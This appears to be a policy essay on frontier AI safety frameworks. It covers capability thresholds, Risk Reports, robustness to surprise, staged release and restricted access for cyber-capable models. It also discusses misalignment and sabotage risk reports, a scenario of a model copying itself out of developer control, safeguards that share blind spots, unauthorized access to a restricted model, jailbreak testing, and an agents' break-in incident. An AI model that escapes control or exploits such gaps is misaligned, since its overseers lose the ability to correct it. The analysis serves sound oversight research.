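A developer that has to act when a model crosses a threshold also decides whether the model has crossed it. Williams and Freund write that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. This could affect honest people too, since someone with a deadline may ask for one more test after a bad result but accept a good one right away.

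Developers can also revise the threshold. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research in February, April and July 2026. In the July revision, it clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady trend would not show. The argument is plausible, but the change excludes a case that some readers would have counted. Anthropic also made the change a week before the date its August report covers.

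Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects every leading developer to change a line or find a way to ignore the event if a model technically crosses the line but seems harmless. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If he is right, the rules matter less than the judgment of the people applying them.

OpenAI has also changed its limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". By September 2026, under the newer framework, it was preparing to release, with stronger safeguards, a model it rated Critical. That decision may be reasonable, but a reader of the original promise would not have expected it.

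### Precautionary activation

The best defence of if-then commitments is that developers have applied safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It applied the safeguards for the High level in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

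Under precautionary activation, a developer applies safeguards unless it can show that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. An error in the forecast then does less damage, because the developer acts sooner when it is uncertain about the model.

OpenAI did this again in the summer of 2026 with Astra, when early tests suggested that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* reports that the company restricted access and strengthened its monitoring and security while the question was still open. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected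 systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, the model would have been less protected for weeks.

Precaution works well when the safeguard already exists and is a small burden compared with the possible harm. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both met these conditions. If Anthropic had not already built its classifiers, being equally cautious would have meant delaying Opus 4, and it's less clear what the company would have done.

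The developer also needs a reason to be uncertain before it will take precautions. If a weak test misses an ability completely, the result looks like a clear pass, and nobody takes precautions. An ability without a threshold doesn't produce an ambiguous result either. Precaution is therefore much better at correcting mistakes about how strong a known ability is than mistakes about which abilities matter.

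Anthropic's treatment of automated research shows how companies may respond when full precaution would be expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the automated research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it liked. It still determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. As a partial precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, and promised the same for later models that were clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This precaution was useful and cost much less than securing the model's weights against a hostile government.

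### Why Anthropic moved to Risk Reports

By early 2026 Anthropic had concluded that thresholds were less useful than it had hoped. Part of its 2023 plan was to announce publicly when a model crossed one, so that governments and competitors would see the danger and adopt strong safeguards together. But an announcement that a company can't rule out a crossing is a weak signal. Anthropic also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that one company probably could not achieve the higher-level safeguards alone.

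Version 3, in February 2026, kept the thresholds but relied on them less, and dropped the implied pledge to pause. The main new requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. Anthropic must give its evidence, describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also review how its practices have changed and whether earlier decisions to use models internally still seem reasonable. Anthropic sets public goals for better safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, but does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

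Reports suit an ambiguous situation better than thresholds do. A threshold requires a yes or no, whereas in a report a company can explain that the risk is probably low, that the evidence is poor and that it has got worse since last time. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Because the reports cover safeguards as well as abilities, they can also reveal failures such as the missing contractor filters. Williams and Freund were initially negative about version 3 but came to see the reports as a gain in openness, especially about internal models. They also worry that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

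The weakness is that a report has no automatic consequence. Under the old scheme, crossing a threshold was supposed to trigger specific safeguards, and everyone could see if they were missing. Now Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway.

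On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A forecast-based scheme needs developers to act on expectations, because waiting for the trend to appear in finished models would take too long. Meeting the threshold triggers plans for tighter security, records of all critical AI development and closer study of the models' behaviour. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

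Outsiders can't easily check the forecast behind that decision. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about acceleration, saying it could help other AI developers. METR's earlier review of misalignment risks, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company made no redactions. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold. But Anthropic stated in November that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. The company could therefore announce that it had met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review.

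Risk Reports also depend on a forecast, because readers have to rely on each one until the next appears. The evidence may be up to 30 days old at publication, and the next report may come six months later. Anthropic reduces this gap by promising a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but this works only if the company notices the increase in risk.

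## What makes a commitment robust to surprise

A commitment is robust to surprise if it still limits harm when the forecast behind it is badly wrong.

A developer that expects its next model to be useless for making nerve agents could promise to add a chemistry filter if the model passes a particular test, or it could promise to limit any new model to a thousand vetted customers in its first month. Suppose the model can help with nerve agents and the test misses it. The promise about the filter never takes effect, but the limit on customers still keeps the model away from nearly everyone who might misuse it. One of the thousand could be malicious, so the limit reduces the harm without ruling it out.

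A promise that passes the test for one kind of surprise can fail it for another. For example, limiting customers' access to a model does nothing if the model breaks out of the developer's own test environment. So it makes sense to repeat the test for a sudden jump in ability, an ability that testers missed, a new combination of model and tools, and an unexpected behaviour.

### Planning without a probability

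In 1921 the economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated risk, which people can measure, from "true" uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it knows from past fires roughly how many in every ten thousand will, and can set its prices accordingly. A frontier developer has no such record, because there have been few frontier models and the next one differs from them in the ways that matter.

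*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes a situation in which people can imagine the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and suggests that AI may be an example. A capability surprise can be worse than this, because the developer may not even have imagined the outcome.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, use the broader term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely events are or how actions lead to consequences. They argue that the usual approach, which they call "predict-then-act", goes wrong here because people either dispute the forecast and decide nothing, or settle on a forecast and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

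In their alternative, robust decision making, analysts work backward from a plan. They test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan and test it again.

RAND used this method in 2007 on a long-range plan by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency had written the plan in 2005 without considering climate change. The analysts tested it against 200 sets of assumptions and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in nearly 120 of them. High costs arose only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

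The analysts then kept the plan's early steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a set level, the agency would take corrective action. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years. That version had 25 failures.

Most of the improvement came from the regular check, which didn't require better climate forecasts. Measuring the gap itself helped, because drought, population growth and trouble with imports would all widen it. A capability threshold is more like a rule that responds only to low rainfall.

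The analysts didn't weight the 200 cases by likelihood, so failing in 120 of them doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure. Water shortages tend to develop slowly enough for a five-year check to catch them, but a frontier model can improve a great deal in a few months.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI developers. Mengesha finds that existing safety frameworks have clear internal triggers but no explicit response to some awkward cases, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and then fails to improve itself. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to such scenarios in advance.

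A developer can't copy the whole method, though. RAND had a computer model of the water system, but nobody has a comparable model of what the next AI system will be able to do or how people will use it. A developer can still start with the plan and look for the assumptions under which it would fail.

### The price of a robust rule

Working backward also helps a developer decide whether a robust rule is worth its cost. Suppose the developer must choose between a tuned rule, which fits the forecast closely, and a robust rule, which is more burdensome but limits the damage if the forecast fails. The costs below are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

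| | Forecast holds | Forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rule | 1 | 100 |
| Robust rule | 10 | 20 |

If p is the chance that the forecast fails, the expected loss is 1 + 99p for the tuned rule and 10 + 10p for the robust one. These are equal when p is 9/89, or about 10%.

| Chance that the forecast fails | Expected cost, tuned rule | Expected cost, robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 10.1 |
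| 5% | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 15.0 |

People who disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 50% can therefore still agree on the robust rule, because they only need to agree that the chance is above about 10%. It can easily be that high for an if-then commitment. Even if each of the commitment's five assumptions had an independent 95% chance of holding, at least one would fail about 23% of the time.

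A developer can also compare the rules by regret, which doesn't require a probability. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best available choice would have cost in the same circumstances. If the forecast holds, a developer with the robust rule spends 10 when it could have spent 1, a regret of 9. If the forecast fails, a developer with the tuned rule has a regret of 80. Someone who wants to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible will choose the robust rule.

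This way of choosing can go badly wrong when failure is very unlikely. If the chance of failure were one in a thousand, the robust rule would impose about nine times as much burden on average as the alternative, yet the regrets would still be 9 and 80. The result also depends heavily on the size of the robust rule's burden. If that burden were 30 when the forecast held and 40 when it failed, the break-even chance would rise from 10% to about 33%. Anyone designing such a rule should therefore work hard to keep its burden low when nothing goes wrong.

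### Five properties

A developer might release a model without anyone knowing that it can help ordinary users break into hospital computers. Five properties of a commitment would limit the harm in that case. For each property, the table gives one promise that lacks it and one that has it.

| Property | A promise that lacks it | A promise that has it |
|---|---|---|
| It triggers without naming the ability in advance | Add a filter if the model passes a chemistry test | Review every new model before giving it access to company systems |
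| It limits exposure while knowledge is thin | Open the model to everyone once it passes its tests | Open it to a thousand customers for the first two weeks |
| It can be reversed | Publish the weights on launch day | Keep the previous version ready to restore |
| It detects the unexpected as well as the listed | Search the logs for known methods of attack | Also investigate activity that nobody can explain |
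| It does not share its blind spots with the other safeguards | Add a second filter trained on the same examples | Limit what the model can reach |

No threshold describes the hospital break-ins, so a rule that takes effect only when a threshold is crossed would not apply to them. The trigger has to be something the developer can observe without knowing what the model can do, such as the arrival of a new model, a change in its access, or an unexplained alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts partly works this way. Harmless models will also set off these triggers, so the response has to be practical for the company to carry out often.

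After release, the damage depends on how many people have the model and who they are. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leads to harm and the developer takes three days to notice. If each person has ten conversations a day, a thousand people will have about three harmful conversations in that time, and ten million will have about 30,000. But a small group also reveals less, and a developer could easily overlook three cases. If a single misuse could kill thousands of people, choosing trustworthy users matters more than keeping their number low.

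Once the developer knows about the break-ins, it has to be able to stop them. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but a company that had published its weights couldn't have rolled back the copies other people had downloaded. Waiting before an irreversible step can also be valuable because the developer may learn more in the meantime. But withdrawing a model doesn't repair a hospital's systems, so reversibility protects best against harm that builds up over time and much less against a single disaster.

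The developer can't reverse anything until somebody notices the problem. A monitor that looks for known attack methods may miss a new one, so the developer also needs less specific sources of information, such as complaints from hospitals, odd patterns of use, or a tester's feeling that something is off. These will produce more false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, and that missed problems let harm accumulate. A developer that promises to investigate anything strange therefore has to give somebody the time to do it.

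The fifth property is about how safeguards work together, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters.

### Layers with the same blind spot

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses 20% of dangerous requests. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all miss the same requests, the share is 20%, and two of the safeguards add nothing.

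Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. For example, all three safeguards might always miss a certain group of requests, perhaps because none of the designers thought of requests in that form. On all other requests, their errors might be independent, with each safeguard still missing 20% of requests overall.

| Share of requests that all three always miss | Share that gets past all three |
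|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

If three safeguards share a blind spot of 10%, adding a fourth of the same kind lowers the total miss rate only from 10.1% to 10.0%. A safeguard that misses half of all requests, but whose errors are unrelated to the others', would lower it to 5.1%. A developer with good filters may therefore gain more from a mediocre safeguard of a different kind than from another good filter.

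Testing each safeguard separately won't reveal the problem, since each one catches 80% of requests in every row. The developer has to run all the safeguards on the same requests and see which requests get past every one. Even then, the result covers only the requests testers thought to include.

Two filters may share a blind spot because their designers used the same training examples. A monitor built from the model it watches may make the same mistakes as that model. For a developer facing surprises, the most serious case is when several safeguards depend on the same forecast. If managers believe a model is too weak to be dangerous, they may leave off the filter, skip the monitoring and relax the limits on access. A single decision can remove several layers at once, as it did in OpenAI's July tests.

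### Preparing for failures nobody has imagined

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have accidents whatever safeguards are in place. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* sets out the theory, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Systems are prone to such accidents if they have two features. One is interactive complexity, which means small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw. The other is tight coupling, which means a failure spreads quickly, with little slack for anyone to stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

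Four things failed together at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

Perrow lists "common-mode connections", where several parts depend on the same thing, among the features that make a system complex. A shared blind spot is a similar weakness. He also reports work by the political scientist Scott Sagan suggesting that extra safety devices can do more harm than good. The extra devices give a system more parts that can interact, and people may take less care if they think a backup will catch their mistakes.

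Perrow recommended abandoning, scaling back or redesigning the most dangerous systems. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) explains that redesigning a system means dividing it into modules, so that a failure in one doesn't cascade through the rest. This advice is useful to AI developers because much of their coupling is a choice. Perrow classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, partly because they can delay or retract mistaken decisions. A developer that gives a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight is tightly coupled, but it can loosen that coupling by releasing the model slowly and keeping the old version running.

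Not every AI accident is normal in Perrow's sense, because he reserved the term for accidents that happened even though everyone tried very hard to be safe. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on management failures, including the choice by Fukushima's operator to ignore warnings about tsunamis. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify either, since staff had traced an alert to the agents' message board two weeks earlier. That is fairly encouraging, because better management can prevent such accidents.

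Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, are more hopeful than Perrow about what people can do. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) looks at "high reliability organizations", which face constant danger but have fewer than their share of accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and firefighting crews. The best of them know that they haven't worked out every way their system can fail. They treat small errors as warnings, avoid simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. When something goes wrong anyway, they rely on spare capacity and improvisation, and let the people who know most decide, whatever their rank.

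The book's main example is a failure. On the evening of 4 May 2000, a crew in New Mexico began a planned burn of 300 acres to clear dangerous undergrowth. The crew's leader had rated the job's difficulty with the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake, so the burn looked easier than it was and the plan called for too few people. At three in the morning he asked for twenty fresh firefighters, and the dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor. When the dispatch office said later that morning that it couldn't release them until he declared that the fire had escaped, he replied that he was trying to prevent that.

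The dispatch office agreed to send a fresh crew after an argument over who would pay, but the crew didn't arrive until eleven, and the fire escaped two hours later. Strong winds then drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. Two of the problems have close equivalents in AI safety frameworks. Staffing depended on a forecast of how hard the job would be, and the dispatch office interpreted the policy to allow reserves only after the failure they were meant to prevent.

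Weick and Sutcliffe advise people to respond strongly to weak signals, which is hard when most weak signals turn out to mean nothing. In a shorter article, also called *Managing the Unexpected*, they warn that plans can make this harder, because people try to fit the problem to the solution they have prepared. A developer can still commit to pausing when something strange happens, and name in advance who will investigate, without deciding beforehand what the investigation should conclude.

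Perrow doubted that alertness would be enough. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he agreed that training and mindfulness help but maintained that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist". He also cited Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, which tested both theories and found high reliability theory inadequate. In that system, the interests of particular groups and pressure to get work done often took priority over safety.

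An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same operations many times, whereas a frontier AI developer replaces its main product every few months, so some of what its staff learn about one model won't apply to the next. This is another reason to doubt that AI developers can be as reliable as a carrier. High reliability practices are still worth adopting, and they would probably have helped OpenAI in June 2026. But staff may not always notice trouble in time, so a developer also needs Perrow's sort of protection, which keeps the damage small when they don't.

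### No rule is robust to everything

A critic can think of a surprise that defeats any given rule. A slow release doesn't help if someone steals the weights during training, and the ability to withdraw a model doesn't help if the harm is done within an hour. Even the water agency's improved plan failed in 25 of 200 cases, and the 200 included only cases the analysts had thought of. Mengesha similarly doubts that prevention would fully contain the risk even if it were 99% reliable.

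All of this is true, but it is an argument only against promising complete safety. A rule can be worth having because it works in many more circumstances than the alternative, as the water plan did once the agency added its regular check. A developer can also use the objection to list the surprises a rule won't cover and look for other measures that do. A company that depends on slow release, for example, would see that it needs separate protection against theft.

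Some of the five properties also depend less than scenario planning does on people predicting what a model might do. For example, a limit on what a model can access works even against actions nobody anticipated, as long as the limit holds.

### Precaution has victims too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more difficult objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). In its strong form, the precautionary principle calls for regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein argues that this "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For instance, they tend to feel a loss more keenly than a benefit they never received.

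A developer that holds back a model good at finding software flaws also holds it back from hospitals that want to fix their systems. If criminals find one of those flaws first, the patients harmed by the attack are victims of the delay. They are much less visible than the victims of a reckless release, because nobody can say for certain that the model would have saved them.

Sunstein's argument defeats rules that count only the dangers of acting, but not comparisons that also count the dangers of not acting. He accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster can make sense. In the earlier example, the robust rule causes a loss of 10 even when nothing goes wrong, and that figure should include the benefits people miss by going without the model. If the loss is 30, the developer needs a much better reason to adopt the rule. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener,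 2020) recommends weighing risks against each other in this way and changing regulation as people learn.

The objection is also a good reason not to plan only for the worst case. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule of eliminating the worst possible outcomes "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He allows exceptions, including when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. One could argue that frontier AI meets this condition, but only by pointing to a particular danger, and that wouldn't justify withholding every new model indefinitely.

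Limited exposure and reversibility reduce the downsides of precaution, because they let some people use a model while the developer learns about it. But some downsides remain. A company can easily end a two-week delay, but ending it doesn't help a hospital that criminals attacked in the meantime. The people with the most to lose from a delay may therefore have the best claim to early access, as Anthropic recognised when it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that defend important software.

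## Staged release and restricted access

Staged release means opening a model to successively larger or less trusted groups, and deciding after each stage whether to continue. For example, a developer might give a new model to a thousand security researchers, then review what happened before deciding whether to admit ten thousand more people. Staged release differs from three similar practices. If the developer plans to launch on a fixed date whatever the researchers find, it is running an ordinary beta test. If it never intends to let anyone else in, the researchers have permanent restricted access. If it gives the public a smaller model, or the same one with its hacking skills blocked, it has released a weaker version.

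Real programmes often mix these approaches, including the one that made the idea well known.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It withheld the full model and published the weights of a much smaller one, then released progressively larger versions over nine months.

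| Month in 2019 | Size of the model OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and talked to other groups that were building similar models. It also gave four outside research groups early access to the full model. They studied how convincing readers found its text, whether extremists could adapt it, how biased it was and whether software could detect its output.

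By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a Cornell study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next-largest version. OpenAI published the full model, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train it to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

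Releasing smaller versions of a model first helps developers predict how people will use the full version only if the extra size doesn't add a new ability. The credibility scores suggest this was a reasonable assumption when the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was released before the full one. But GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic rose from 8% to 80% between two sizes, which shows how the assumption could fail. Releasing the full model to some users before others avoids this problem because developers can observe how the early users use the full model.

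### Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, fix them, and share what they learned where they could. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay per token, and promised a public report within 90 days.

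Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got past the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement and kept using it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that they didn't use it for hacking and quotes Anthropic as saying it is investigating possible access through a contractor's systems. Restricting a model to a small group of trusted users limits harm only if the developer can keep everyone else out, including people who try to get in through its suppliers.

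The programme then grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, and Glasswing partners | Fable 5 for the public; Mythos 5 for partners |
| 21 August | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Results of Mythos 5 security scans, without direct access to the model |
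| 6 October | Security professionals who apply | Mythos and other models, in three access tiers |

The June expansion brought in power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

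Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards, and didn't find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The public therefore got a weaker version for hacking, and its safety depends on the classifiers recognising dangerous requests. If the model has a dangerous ability in a field the classifiers don't cover, everyone has access to it.

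The August change is more interesting as protection against surprise. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Customers of its scanning product receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't make requests of the model. This prevents them from asking for an exploit, and also blocks many harmful requests that nobody has thought of. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so it matters that customers scan only code they own.

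In October Anthropic replaced invitations with applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
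| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

Individuals have to show a government identity document, while red teams need evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. With some exemptions, Anthropic keeps data on what members do so it can look for misuse. It can withdraw access at any time. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. The tiers look more like permanent restricted access than a staged release, because nobody has promised that the public will eventually get what the Specialized users have.

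### What the head start achieved

Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has been much slower to benefit. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain these projects, and they had patched 75. The disclosure dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the position on 2 November, counting flaws of every severity:

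| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The dashboard covers flaws found by several Claude models and leaves out fixes Glasswing partners made to their own products, so it understates what the programme achieved. But a published patch protects users only once they install it.

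The pace of patching is limited by how fast people can confirm each flaw, write it up and design a fix. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that is generally available, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but outsiders can still check what Anthropic has published. Garrity (2026) did so for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or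 critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed only 202. The outside firms' reviews suggest that most of the flaws are real, but probably far fewer are serious than the headlines implied.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot in which users who proved their identity could get fewer refusals when doing security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the difficulty both companies face in judging requests, since a program's owner and a thief can use identical words to ask for its flaws. OpenAI therefore considers who is asking as well as what they ask for.

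A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that is less likely to refuse security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much shorter list of participants. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI objects to choosing "who gets to defend themselves" and prefers objective checks that it can automate. However, Willison (2026) points out that users still had to fill in a separate application to get the best tools. The comparison also makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI was opening up a variant of a model already on sale, whereas Anthropic was deciding what to do with an unreleased model that it considered much more dangerous.

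The two systems have since become more alike. By May, OpenAI had three levels of access to GPT-5.5, from a version with ordinary safeguards to a permissive one with stronger checks on users. In August it reorganised its offer to cybersecurity defenders as Daybreak. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the upper tier, Daybreak Red, includes a model that can find unknown flaws and develop exploit chains.

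Google also limited access to a leading model in 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in October, when only selected users could run it. Limited access doesn't by itself show a staged release, because a company may be short of chips or want feedback from its best customers. The important question for safety is whether the company would stop adding users if the first ones reported problems.

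All of these schemes disadvantage people outside them. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by June, but it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A small hospital is unlikely to get access that way. Defenders who used the public models also met high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

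### What a clean stage can prove

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million conversations. The chance that it happens at least once in 100,000 test conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 9.5%, so the testers will most likely miss it.

Testers who see no failures in n conversations can still estimate how high the model's failure rate might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as a rough upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the limit is 3 per 100,000. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate at that limit would produce 3,000 failures a day.

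| Conversations in the stage | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | Upper limit on the failure rate if none appear | Failures per day at that limit, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 per 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 per 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 per million | 300 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 3 per 10 million | 30 |

These figures hold only if users report every failure. If they report only one in ten, a stage of a million conversations has the same 9.5% chance of revealing the problem as a stage of 100,000 with perfect reporting.

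This arithmetic is a good reason to expand access in steps rather than rely on a small test to clear a model for worldwide use. After n conversations without a failure, a next stage ten times as large should produce at most about 30 failures (3/n × 10n), whatever n is. A developer that jumps from 100,000 conversations to 100 million risks 3,000 on the first day. Thirty failures might be acceptable if they were rude answers, but not if they were working attacks on hospitals.

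### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by putting the same query to a model many times, or by calculating directly how likely a particular answer is. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison gas in an ordinary test, with one answer per query, may still explain it once in ten thousand attempts. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

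Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, and a larger sample will usually contain a worse one. The researchers found that if p is the elicitation probability of the worst query expected among n, then −log p shrinks roughly as a power of n. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of sample size, and extend the line to larger samples.

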